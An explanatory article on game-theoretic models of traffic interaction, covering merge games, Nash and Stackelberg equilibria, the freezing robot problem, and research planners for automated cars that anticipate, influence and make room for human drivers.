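# Game Theory of Traffic Interaction: How Drivers and Automated Cars Choose Actions While Predicting Each Other

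## What makes a traffic encounter a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Drivers often face such choices. For example, a driver on a slip road may want to join a motorway lane where another car is already travelling, or two cars may meet where a parked van leaves room for only one. In each case, the best action for one driver depends on what the other is about to do, and vice versa. Traffic engineers use game theory to describe how people settle these encounters, and developers of automated cars use it to help their vehicles take part in them.

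Much of driving needs no game theory. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) defines a "space-sharing conflict" as a situation in which there is good reason to think that at least two road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. Their behaviour is interactive if it would have been different without the conflict. By this definition, a driver who slows because a van is edging out of a side street is interacting with the van, while a driver who slows for a bend is not interacting with anyone.

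### Predicting first, planning second

Most automated cars handle other road users in sequence. Software detects them (perception), forecasts their paths over the next few seconds (prediction), chooses a path for the car itself (planning) and turns that path into steering and braking (control). The planner treats the forecast as fixed. According to *CoPlanner* (2025), this separation simplifies the engineering but can under-represent how the car and the vehicles around it respond to each other. The sequence was still the predominant design in 2026, according to *INTERACT* (2026), a proposal for a more interactive planner.

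The software forecasts the other car's path before it picks a path for its own car, so the forecast cannot depend on that choice. But many human drivers slow down when a car signals and edges towards their lane. An experienced driver facing a lane without a gap would expect someone to open one, while a planner with a fixed forecast cannot take that response into account. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) lists dense merging, narrow passages and unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) as the situations where this causes the most trouble, with the car becoming excessively cautious or ending up in deadlock.

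Letting the forecast depend on the plan, which seems the obvious fix, makes the reasoning circular, because the car then needs each one before it can work out the other. Game theory handles this kind of circularity by looking for combinations of choices in which each choice is a sensible response to the others.

### The merge game

In a small example with invented numbers, cars A and B approach the point where a slip road joins a lane. Each commits to going or yielding without seeing the other's choice.

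| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A gets −100, B gets −100 | A gets 2, B gets −1 |
| **A yields** | A gets −1, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

A and B are the *players*. A player is any decision-maker in the model, such as a human driver, a pedestrian or an automated car. The numbers are *payoffs*, and each player tries to get the largest payoff it can. A payoff combines concerns such as progress, comfort and safety into one number. Here, going first has a payoff of 2, and a short wait has a payoff of −1. If both hesitate, each gets −2, because they waste time and still have to settle who passes. If they crash, each gets −100.

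A *strategy* is a rule for what a player does in each situation it may face. The merge game has only one situation, so the simplest strategies are "go" and "yield". A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B yields, A's best response is to go, since 2 is higher than −2. If B goes, A's best response is to yield, since −1 is higher than −100.

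So neither action is best for A in every case. Game theorists call an action that is best whatever the others do a dominant strategy, and a player who has one does not need to predict the others. Lin and Tian (2025) give an example in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, where a car meets another that is merging. If the other car merges early, the first car earns 2 by yielding and 1 by accelerating. If it merges late, the first car earns 5 by yielding and 3 by accelerating, so it should yield either way. They add that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

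Without dominant strategies, the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, write uᵢ for player i's payoff, sᵢ* for its equilibrium strategy and s₋ᵢ* for the strategies of everyone else. The condition is

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ.

In the table, if A goes and B yields, A would drop from 2 to −2 by yielding, and B would drop from −1 to −100 by going. Neither gains by changing its action alone, so this is an equilibrium. By symmetry, so is the reverse, in which B goes and A yields. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because either car could gain 99 by yielding if both go, or 4 by going if both yield.

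These two equilibria are *pure*: each player takes one action for certain. There is a third, in which the players use *mixed* strategies, meaning that they choose each action with some probability. Let p be the probability that B goes. Then A can expect

- from going: −100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 102p
- from yielding: −1p − 2(1 − p) = −2 + p

A is willing to mix only if going and yielding have equal expected payoffs, since otherwise A would take the better one. Setting 2 − 102p = −2 + p gives p = 4/103, about 0.039. The game is symmetric, so A must also go with probability 4/103 to keep B indifferent. Both cars then yield in (99/103)² of encounters, about 92%. Exactly one car goes in about 7.5%, and both go and crash in (4/103)², about 0.15%.

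The 4/103 can also be read as the share of drivers in a population who go, so no driver has to choose at random. A driver can't tell from outside which kind of driver is approaching.

In the mixed equilibrium, each car averages about −1.96, which is worse than the −1 that the yielding car gets in either pure equilibrium. A larger crash penalty makes the mixed equilibrium safer but slower. With a penalty of C, each car goes with probability p = 4/(C + 3), so at C = 1,000 both cars yield more than 99% of the time.

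Nash equilibrium alone does not determine which of the two orderly outcomes will occur. In practice, priority signs, habits and small differences in position or speed often determine the outcome.

### Four ways to join a forecast to a plan

The merge game also shows how a planner's design can affect what an automated car does. Suppose the car is in A's position and has a fixed forecast that B will go with probability q. By the same arithmetic as before, going is better than yielding only if q is below 4/103, which means the forecast chance that B yields must be above 96%. If that chance is 90%, going is worth −8.2 and yielding −1.9, so the car waits. It waits again for the next car with the same forecast, even if that driver would have yielded had it moved.

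*Driving is a Game* (2025) calls this a "human leader" design, because the car adapts to a forecast of what people will do. Most existing systems work this way, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* (2025). The reverse design, the "robot leader", forecasts B's reply to each action that A might take. If A goes, B's best reply is to yield, so A goes every time. The review *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern in full-scale planners, where forecasts conditioned on the car's own plan lead to more aggressive driving and forecasts that ignore the plan lead to more passive driving. *INTERACT* argues that reversing the roles doesn't solve the problem, because the influence still runs in only one direction.

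A "joint" design chooses both cars' actions at once under a common objective. In the merge game, the total payoff is 1 if exactly one car goes, −4 if both yield and −200 if both go. A joint planner would therefore choose a plan in which one car goes and the other yields, and count on B to follow it. If the planner sends A first but B also goes, the total payoff is −200. For this reason, *Driving is a Game* associates joint designs with overconfidence. The "co-leader" design lets the forecast of B's actions and the plan for A adjust to each other without assuming that the two cars want the same thing, and it comes closest to a Nash equilibrium.

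### The freezing robot

Roboticists found that fixed forecasts cause problems among pedestrians before this became a prominent concern for cars. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

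A simple forecast assumes each person keeps moving at their present speed, and its error grows with time. If the estimate of someone's speed is off by 0.3 metres per second, the forecast position is off by 1.5 metres after five seconds and 3 metres after ten. In a busy room, circles of that radius marking where each person might be soon cover the floor. Researchers had therefore tried to shrink the circles with better models of individual movement, or by capping the uncertainty.

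Trautman and Krause argued that this misses the cause. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), gives the example of a robot that knows exactly where each person will walk and meets several people coming towards it shoulder to shoulder. Their forecast paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go all the way round, even if they would gladly have let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot that didn't expect people to make room took such a wide detour that it hit a wall. People get through crowds by adjusting to one another and making room, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. Forecasting each person separately leaves this out, however accurate the forecasts are.

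Their remedy was a model that forecasts everyone's movement together, including the robot's. It starts with a separate probability forecast for each path. Then, for every pair of walkers and every future moment, it multiplies the probability of the combined paths by a factor 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, α (between 0 and 1) sets the strength of the effect and h sets the safety margin. At large distances the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. At short distances it approaches 1 − α, which makes near-collisions less probable, so the joint forecast favors paths that avoid one another. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the next step of its own path in it, observes the crowd and repeats. The model has no payoffs or equilibrium, so it is not strictly a game, but as in a game, the robot's movement and everyone else's depend on each other.

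In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a cooperative model in 2013 with 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of a crowded university cafeteria at lunchtime. Near a density of one person per square metre, the best version of the model did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a purely reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which the researchers acknowledge probably influenced the crowd. They also acknowledge that the method assumes its forecast of human behaviour is right, which is probably untrue. A wrong guess about whether someone will make room is far more dangerous at motorway speed than in a cafeteria.

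In the merge game, the frozen state is the outcome where both cars yield. It is the only crash-free outcome that is not an equilibrium, because either car would do better by going if the other kept yielding.

### Kita's model of merging and giving way

Hideyuki Kita's *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999) was an early application of game theory to real traffic. Earlier studies of merging had considered only how traffic on the main road affects the joining car. Kita pointed out that the joining car also affects main-road traffic, because a driver in the outermost through lane often moves over one lane to make room. The model is a game between the drivers of one merging car and one through car. The merging driver either merges or stays in the acceleration lane, where joining cars gather speed, and the through driver either gives way or does not. The game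 is non-cooperative, meaning that each driver acts independently, and non-zero-sum, meaning that one driver's gain need not be the other's loss.

According to the project's *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, Kita linked each driver's payoff to driving conditions such as time to collision. This is the number of seconds until two cars would hit if neither changed course or speed. The model also includes the time left before the acceleration lane runs out. A driver near the end of the lane is therefore in a different game from one who has just entered it, and the model can show where along the lane drivers tend to merge or give way.

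Kita used videotapes of real merges to obtain the payoffs, but the tapes show only what drivers did, not what they wanted. According to the summary of *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, Kita solved the game with mixed strategies. These help a researcher infer payoffs from recorded actions, because any set of payoffs then implies a probability for each of the four combinations of actions. The researcher can look for the payoffs whose probabilities best match the tapes.

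Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, describe a later version of this procedure. They used 45 minutes of vehicle tracks from a motorway in Emeryville, California, and kept 397 encounters in which both cars were moving at 10 kilometres per hour or more. They counted a through driver as giving way if the car was slowing by at least 0.25 metres per second squared. In their payoff table, the penalty for merging in front of someone who does not give way rises with the square of the car's speed, as the energy of a crash does. The ramp driver's payoff from holding back depends on the distance left in the acceleration lane.

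Estimating the weights on these terms is circular, because each driver's choice depends on what that driver expects the other to do. Arbis and Dixit start with a guess at the probabilities of merging and giving way, find the weights that make the recorded choices most likely, and compute new probabilities from those weights. They repeat this until the probabilities stop changing. Unlike Kita, they also allow for driver errors, so drivers are more likely to choose the better action but not certain to.

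Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, object that Kita's model gives drivers perfect information, as if they immediately knew everything that had happened, and keeps speeds constant during the merge. Their own model repeats the game as the cars approach each other and carries earlier results forward. It correctly predicted about 86% of the choices in recorded merges. They also leave out the lane change that Kita had called giving way because, they argue, through drivers usually make it upstream, before any real interaction with the merging car. The modeller therefore partly decides what counts as an action in these models.

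A model can match recorded choices well and still be unsafe to drive by. *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) tested three merging games, including Kang and Rakha's, against an older rule-based model in simulated traffic. In heavy traffic the games let through roughly 8,700 to 10,100 vehicles an hour, compared with about 7,300 for the rules, but all three games produced some crashes and the rules produced none. This was partly because simulated cars that were still trying to merge at the end of their lane did so even if it was dangerous. The payoffs also only penalized collisions, whereas the older model was designed to prevent them. Matrix games are still in use. In *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025), an automated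 car solves one to choose the gap it will merge into.

### What a model has to specify

The merge game's table does not show several decisions made in setting up the game, including who the players are. Kita and most later researchers include two drivers because they consider the interaction between these two more important than those with other vehicles nearby. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes a large family of methods that model a single vehicle and treat everyone else as part of the environment. These methods require less computation, but they leave out the two-way influence that makes an encounter a game.

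The model also needs payoffs that represent what each player wants, and small changes in them can change the equilibria. Suppose B is a courteous driver who gets a payoff of 3 from yielding, whatever A does. Yielding then becomes B's dominant strategy, and the only remaining equilibrium has A going first.

A game's description must also include what each player knows, because A may not know that B is courteous. According to *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, most lane-change games assume complete information, meaning each driver knows the other's payoffs. Real drivers have to guess them from movement and context. For this reason, Lin and Tian report, models of merging often use Bayesian games, in which each player holds probabilities over what kind of driver the other is.

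The order of moves can change the result even if the payoffs stay the same. In the merge game, both cars choose at once. If A could commit first and B could see it, A would go and B would yield, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) bases the choice between these two models on whether an encounter is closer to simultaneous negotiation or to sequential commitment. This can be hard to judge on a slip road because both drivers keep adjusting as they approach.

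Finally, a model must specify how deeply the players reason. In a Nash equilibrium, each driver's expectation of the other is correct, which is a strong assumption for strangers who meet for four seconds. In the merge game, a driver who expects the other to choose at random will yield, and a driver who expects the other to reason this way and yield will go.

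## What changes when one driver moves first?

The merge game has two pure equilibria, and nothing in its table chooses between them. The choice becomes easy if one driver can act first where the other can see it. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when a leader commits first and a follower best-responds to what the leader does. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm sets its output before its rivals. In symbols, the leader L picks the strategy s_L that maximises

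u_L(s_L, BR(s_L)),

where BR(s_L) is the follower's best response to s_L. The leader has to solve the follower's problem before its own.

In the merge game, the driver who chooses first goes ahead and the other yields. Going ahead gives a payoff of 2 and yielding gives −1, so choosing first raises either driver's payoff by 3 compared with choosing second.

The first mover's advantage depends on the other driver noticing the commitment. A turn signal is a weaker commitment than having the car halfway across the line, because a driver who has only signaled can still easily change course. Suppose there is a chance p that B has not noticed and goes anyway. Going is then worth 2 − 102p to A, and yielding is worth −1, because B would take the opening. A should therefore go only if p is below 3/102, which means being more than about 97% sure that B will yield.

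### The gap-sharing game

In the merge game, the leader can only pick the better of two equilibria that already exist. Leading can also create a new outcome when the cars choose how much to do. Suppose a third car needs to join between cars 1 and 2, and a comfortable gap takes a total speed change of 2 metres per second. Car 1, in front, speeds up by u₁, and car 2, behind, slows down by u₂. (In this game u₁ and u₂ are speed changes, not payoffs.) Each car i tries to minimise the cost

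uᵢ² + (2 − u₁ − u₂)².

The term uᵢ² represents car i's own discomfort, and (2 − u₁ − u₂)² represents the danger of a cramped gap, which both cars share. A cost is a negative payoff, so a lower cost is better.

Setting the derivative of car 1's cost to zero gives its best response, u₁ = 1 − u₂/2. Likewise, car 2's best response is u₂ = 1 − u₁/2. Each car makes half a unit less effort for each extra unit the other makes. If both cars choose at once, both equations hold only at u₁ = u₂ = 2/3, the Nash equilibrium.

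If car 1 moves first, it can put car 2's best response, u₂ = 1 − u₁/2, into its own cost. The missing part of the gap becomes 2 − u₁ − (1 − u₁/2) = 1 − u₁/2, so car 1 minimises u₁² + (1 − u₁/2)². It chooses u₁ = 0.4, and car 2 replies with u₂ = 0.8.

| | Car 1's change | Car 2's change | Missing gap | Car 1's cost | Car 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (Nash) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
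| Car 1 leads (Stackelberg) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

The leader does less because the follower, car 2, will make up half of whatever the leader leaves undone. The gap ends up smaller, and the total cost rises from 1.78 to 2.08.

The leader's 0.4 is not a best response to the follower's 0.8. Once car 2 has chosen 0.8, car 1 could cut its cost from 0.80 to 0.72 by raising its own change to 0.6. The leader's solution therefore holds only if car 1 cannot revise its choice, an odd assumption for a car that replans several times a second.

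### Planning through a person's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put an automated car in the leader's role. Their planner judges each plan for the car by working out how a human driver nearby would respond to it. Write x for the present positions, headings and speeds, u_R for the robot car's planned steering and acceleration, and u_H for the human's. R_R and R_H are the two players' rewards, added up over the planning horizon. The planner then solves

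- u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)
- u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

One car's optimisation contains the other's, as in the gap-sharing game, where car 1 put car 2's best response into its own cost function. The car plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again, a method called *receding-horizon planning*.

Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the full account of this work and explains why the planner does not solve the complete game, in which neither player knows the other's reward. Solving it takes a prohibitive amount of computation even when the players have only a few possible actions, and no known method could handle continuous steering and braking. It would also often be unclear which equilibrium to use, and people do not solve games in everyday tasks. Sadigh instead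 assumed that the human best-responds to the car's plan without trying to influence it, and that the human predicts the plan correctly because the horizon is short enough for a person to extrapolate what the car is doing.

Sadigh estimated the human's reward from people's driving in a simulator, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates the payoffs that would explain recorded behaviour. Sadigh did this once, in advance, and used the same reward for every driver.

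To improve a plan, the planner needs to know how the car's reward changes when the plan changes slightly. That rate has two parts:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H*/du_R).

The part ∂R_R/∂u_R is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The rest, the influence term, is the effect that comes through the human's reaction. The factor du_H*/du_R is awkward because u_H* is itself the result of an optimisation. But at the human's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it has to stay zero as u_R changes. Differentiating that condition gives

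du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R).

In the gap-sharing game, car 2's cost has a second derivative of 4 in u₂ and a cross derivative of 2, so du₂/du₁ = −2/4 = −1/2, the half-unit response found earlier. At the Nash point, the direct effect of u₁ on car 1's cost is zero. The influence term there is +2/3, so car 1's cost rises with u₁ when car 2's reaction is included, and the leader reduces its effort. Without the influence term, the planner would stay at the Nash solution.

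#### What the planner did

Sadigh and colleagues gave the car a reward for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed, and in some runs added a reward for a particular change in the human's driving. They did not program it to signal. With a reward for slowing the human down, the car merged in front of the person, predicting that the person would brake. With a reward for moving the human sideways, it straddled two lanes so that the person would take the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the person would go first.

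The car sometimes influenced the human driver without being rewarded for it, because doing so helped the car reach its goal. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merged behind the human driver when its planner treated the human as a moving obstacle. When the planner accounted for the human's reaction, it predicted that the human would brake, and the car merged ahead.

Ten people, all licensed for at least two years, then drove against the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. Each scenario compared the ordinary reward with one that included an effect on the human.

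- In the braking scenario, people drove significantly slower when the car planned to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001, for squared speed).
- In the lane scenario, people moved further left or further right, according to which the car was rewarded for (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001).
- At the intersection, significantly more people went first when the car backed up (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

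These results are strong evidence that the car could push these ten drivers in the direction it planned, but weaker evidence of how far, since the drivers did not match the predicted path exactly. Drivers in a simulator also face no risk of injury, so they may give way more or less readily than they would on a road. Sadigh named other limits: the simulator was simple, the horizon was short, drivers differ in style, and the method handled only one human driver at a time.

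The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that planning for how people will respond to the car was more efficient than treating them as moving obstacles. It also adds manoeuvres that probe a driver to find out, for instance, whether they are paying attention. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the method as an approximate solution of a leader-follower game and its results as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer".

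### People are not pure followers

Assertive driving by an automated car is safe only if the human driver gives way. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein, Sadigh and colleagues objected that the 2016 method models the human as a pure follower, who treats the car's path as fixed and adapts to it without trying to change it. The method also assumes that the human can see or exactly predict a plan that exists only inside the car's computer. Fisac and colleagues considered this hardly realistic beyond very short time horizons.

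A shorter planning horizon makes the assumption more plausible, but then the car cannot plan an overtake that takes several seconds. Fisac and colleagues split the problem into two levels. A strategic game covers the next 5 seconds with a simplified model of how cars move. A tactical planner covers only the next 0.5 seconds with a detailed model, and uses the strategic game's solution to evaluate where the car should be at the end of that half-second.

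The strategic game is a feedback game, in which each action depends on the current situation. Such a strategy is called a *feedback strategy*, whereas an *open-loop strategy* is a fixed plan of actions over time. The automated car still leads, but only within each half-second step. The human sees the car's current action and responds, and the car then chooses again from the new situation. The human can therefore affect what the car does next, and the value of each of the human's options includes this effect.

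The computer solves the game backwards on a grid of possible situations:

1. At the end of the 5 seconds, it sets the future value of every situation to zero for both players.
2. It steps back half a second. For each situation s, each car action a_A and each human action a_H, it adds the human's immediate reward to the human's value in the situation that would follow. Call the sum Q_H.
3. It turns these sums into probabilities, P(a_H | s, a_A) ∝ exp(Q_H(s, a_A, a_H)). The human probably picks a good action but sometimes errs, a choice rule known as *quantal response*.
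4. With these probabilities, it averages the car's immediate reward plus its future value for each a_A. It stores the action with the highest average and the value that each player can expect.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the present, ten steps in all.

A grid over the full state of two cars, which has eight dimensions, would be too large. The simplified game keeps only the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and the automated car's position across it, on a grid of 101 × 17 × 43 points, or about 74,000 situations. A richer version lets the human change lanes too and has about 227,000. Fisac and colleagues computed the values in advance and stored them in a table. While driving, the tactical planner maximises

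r_A(x⁰, u⁰) + … + r_A(xᴹ, uᴹ) + V_A(g(xᴹ)),

where r_A is the car's reward at each tenth of a second, u stands for both cars' actions, M = 5 is the last step, g translates the detailed situation into the simplified one, and V_A is the stored value.

#### Merging and overtaking

Fisac and colleagues compared this planner with the tactical planner alone on a simulated two-lane motorway. The automated car's objective favored the left lane, a position ahead of the human and a slightly higher speed.

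In an easy merge, the automated car began ahead of the human driver in the right lane. It moved left in front of the human with both planners, but sooner with the two-level planner. In a harder merge, the car began behind the human. It completed the merge with the two-level planner, but with the tactical planner it passed the human and then stayed in the right lane.

The planners differed most clearly when the car began behind the human in the same lane. The tactical planner accelerated, braked and stayed behind. The two-level planner with the smaller grid changed lanes, passed at up to 39.94 metres per second (about 144 kilometres an hour), which was 4.94 above its target, and moved back in front. With the larger grid, the planner could also represent the human moving over, so the car first drove up close behind to press the human to change lanes, and overtook on the right only if that failed.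 This tailgating counts against the method, although it results largely from the reward, which valued being ahead and did not penalise intimidation enough. Fisac and colleagues note that a designer can add terms for comfort and for other people's safety.

The two-level planner's longer horizon does not fully explain its advantage over the tactical planner. Fisac and colleagues tested this by extending the tactical planner's horizon to 2 seconds and starting its search from several different manoeuvres, which made it too slow for real use. It still failed to overtake. When the human held a steady 24 metres per second, the planner approached fast and then braked abruptly, because at each step it predicted that the human would accelerate hard to get out of its way. This failure came from a wrong assumption about what the human knows, which a longer horizon did not correct.

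They also tried putting the influence term from the 2016 method back into the tactical level. In the hard merge, the car tried to move left before it had passed the human, and the two collided. In other situations the term made no difference. Since it also takes substantially more computation, they left it out. The short-range planner instead adjusts the car's plan and the predicted human path in turn, each responding to the other, which is closer to a Nash solution.

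The car's choice also depended on confidence in the human model, set by the precision parameter in step 3. A higher value means the modelled human errs less often. The car overtook at a value of 1 and stayed behind below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made overtaking too risky.

The "human" in all of these tests was another trajectory optimiser, with an accurate prediction of the car's next half-second. The results are good evidence that the pure-follower assumption can cause a crash, but they don't show whether a noisily rational model predicts real people better. The method also needs a stored table for each kind of road, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Fisac and colleagues limited it to pairs.

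### Making the leader courteous

A better model of the human does not make a selfish leader considerate. In the gap-sharing game, car 1 predicts car 2 perfectly and uses the prediction to hand over most of the work. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, changed what the leader tries to achieve. They kept the leader-follower model of 2016 and added a courtesy term to the car's cost:

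C_R = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}.

C_self is the car's ordinary cost, and C_H is the human's cost given what the car does. C_alt is the human's cost in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much weight the car gives to making the human worse off. Because of the maximum, the car's total cost rises when it leaves the human worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't fall when it leaves the human better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with psychological research in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

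How a courteous automated car acts depends on the alternative used to judge whether it inconveniences the human driver. The alternative can be that the automated car is absent, that it does everything it can to help the human, or that it carries on as before. In one simulated encounter, a human wanted to turn right as an automated car approached from the left. When the alternative was an absent or helpful car, the courteous car slowed down and let the human turn. When the alternative was a car that kept its speed, the courteous car went first without penalty, because the human would have had to wait anyway.

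The gap-sharing game reproduces this. If the alternative is that car 1 makes the whole adjustment, car 2's alternative cost is zero, and the leader's best choice becomes u₁ = 2(1 + 2λ)/(5 + 2λ). At λ = 0 this is the selfish 0.4. At λ = 0.5 it is 2/3, the same split as in the Nash equilibrium, and at λ = 1 the leader does more than the follower, about 0.86 against 0.57. If the alternative is that car 1 does nothing, car 2's alternative cost is 2. Car 2's cost with a selfish leader is 1.28, so the selfish leader already counts as perfectly courteous.

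In simulated lane changes, a car with a larger courtesy weight λ left a larger gap in front of the human, who then braked less. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. At a left turn, the selfish car crossed in front of an oncoming human and forced them to brake, while the courteous car waited. A high enough λ produced odd behavior on a road with one lane blocked, where the automated car reversed to hold back a third vehicle until the human had passed. The car's courtesy extended only to the human driver, so it gave very little weight to the third vehicle's delay.

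Sun and colleagues also asked whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 left lane changes from recordings of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and used 100 of them to estimate two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning. Both functions covered speed, comfort, progress towards the target lane and distance to other cars, and one also included the courtesy term. An extra term can hardly worsen the fit to the data used to estimate it, so the meaningful comparison was on the other 53 lane changes. There, the function with the courtesy term produced paths that were clearly closer to those the drivers had taken and left more room for the driver behind.

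This supports the idea that drivers take some account of the inconvenience they cause, but a driver who leaves more room also lowers the risk of being hit from behind, and the fitted term cannot separate the two motives. The data also cover only one manoeuvre on one motorway. Even if the estimate of human courtesy is right, designers may want an automated car to be more or less courteous than people are, and Sun and colleagues found no good rule for setting λ. Being courteous to several people at once is harder still, because making room for one may delay another.

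### Nash and Stackelberg controllers on model cars

Most of the work above used simulation. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) tested both kinds of equilibrium on physical one-tenth-scale cars with onboard sensors and computers. They sent pairs of cars along straight paths that crossed at an intersection.

The Nash and Stackelberg controllers both choose from a short list of accelerations and predict 1.5 seconds ahead. Each car's cost function combines deviation from its desired speed, control effort and closeness to the other car. The Nash controller treats the cars alike and searches for the pair of accelerations that minimises a single combined function, whose lowest point is a Nash equilibrium. The Stackelberg controller has a setting that makes its car the leader or the follower. It finds the follower's best reply to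 each action the leader could take, then picks the leader's best action given those replies. Both controllers ran 100 times a second.

| Encounter on the model cars | Mean time (ms) | Longest time (ms) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal distances | 0.037 | 0.112 | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Nash, one car closer | 0.047 | 0.127 | The cars cross in order |
| Leader and follower, equal distances | 0.277 | 0.762 | Leader crosses, follower yields |
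| Leader and follower, follower closer | 0.286 | 0.523 | Order depends on role and position |
| Two leaders | 0.278 | 0.700 | Collision |
| Two followers | 0.278 | 0.697 | Both yield |

The Stackelberg controller took roughly six to eight times as long to compute as the Nash controller on average, but both were well within the time limit. With two cars and few actions, computing time gives little reason to prefer either. Kataria and colleagues note that Nash methods can need substantially more computation as the number of players and actions grows.

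The outcomes differ much more. The Nash controller had no way to break a tie, so two cars in equal positions waited for each other indefinitely. Assigned roles broke the tie, but only if the cars agreed on them. If both cars act as leaders, they get the merge game's payoff of −100, and if both act as followers, they get −2. The leader still yielded when the predicted cost of a collision was high enough, for instance because the other car held a constant speed and ignored everyone.

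A car's role also affected how it responded when the other car behaved unexpectedly. In one test, the other car approached quickly and then braked. The Nash car and the Stackelberg follower had already stopped and stayed stopped even after the way was clear, while the Stackelberg leader went through.

Kataria and colleagues first ran the two-leader case in simulation, where they reported that one car yielded. They attribute the collision between the real cars to noisy estimates of position and speed, which can change the action a controller selects. The simulation may have been less safe than their description suggests, because the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other and a one-tenth-scale car is nearly 20 centimetres wide. Either way, the real cars crashed because each controller predicted that the other car would give way. The experimenters set the roles before each run,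 whereas two strangers arriving at a junction have to work them out from what they can see.

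## When both orders of passing are stable, what decides who goes first?

Two strangers who reach a merge at the same moment have no one to assign them roles. Both may know that one should go and the other yield, but disagree about who goes. Suppose each driver picks one of the merge game's two pure equilibria at random and plays their own part in it. In half of the encounters they pick the same one and pass in order. In a quarter, both go and crash, and in the last quarter both yield. The average payoff is (2 − 1 − 100 − 2)/4 = −25.25 per driver, far worse than the −1.96 of the mixed equilibrium, even though each driver was aiming for an outcome in which they pass in order.

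Game theorists call this problem *equilibrium selection*. It gets harder as more road users arrive, since five cars that must cross the same spot one at a time can do so in 120 different orders. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) warn in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* that even when one equilibrium is best for everybody, it may be too optimistic to expect the others to find it.

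### Traffic lights as correlated equilibria

A traffic light solves the problem from outside the game. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the matching concept in 1974. In a *correlated equilibrium*, everyone follows a shared signal because no one gains by ignoring it. The signal picks a combination of actions with some probability and shows each player only their own part. Write μ(a, b) for the probability that it recommends action a to player i and b to the others. The signal is a correlated equilibrium if

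Σ μ(a, b) · [uᵢ(a, b) − uᵢ(a′, b)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative a′, where the sum runs over b. In other words, a player who has seen the recommendation, and who expects the others to follow theirs, cannot do better with another action.

In the merge game, a light that shows green to one car and red to the other passes this test easily.

| The light shows | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
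|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | −2 |
| Red | −1 | −100 |

If each car gets green half the time, each averages a payoff of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, compared with −1.96 in the mixed equilibrium.

The payoffs in the table do not depend on how often A gets a green light. If A has green in 90% of encounters, A averages 1.7 and B averages −0.7, but B still does best to obey. A fixed priority sign is the extreme case, in which B always yields and gets −1. The theory therefore explains why drivers obey a light, but the engineer must decide how fairly to divide the green time.

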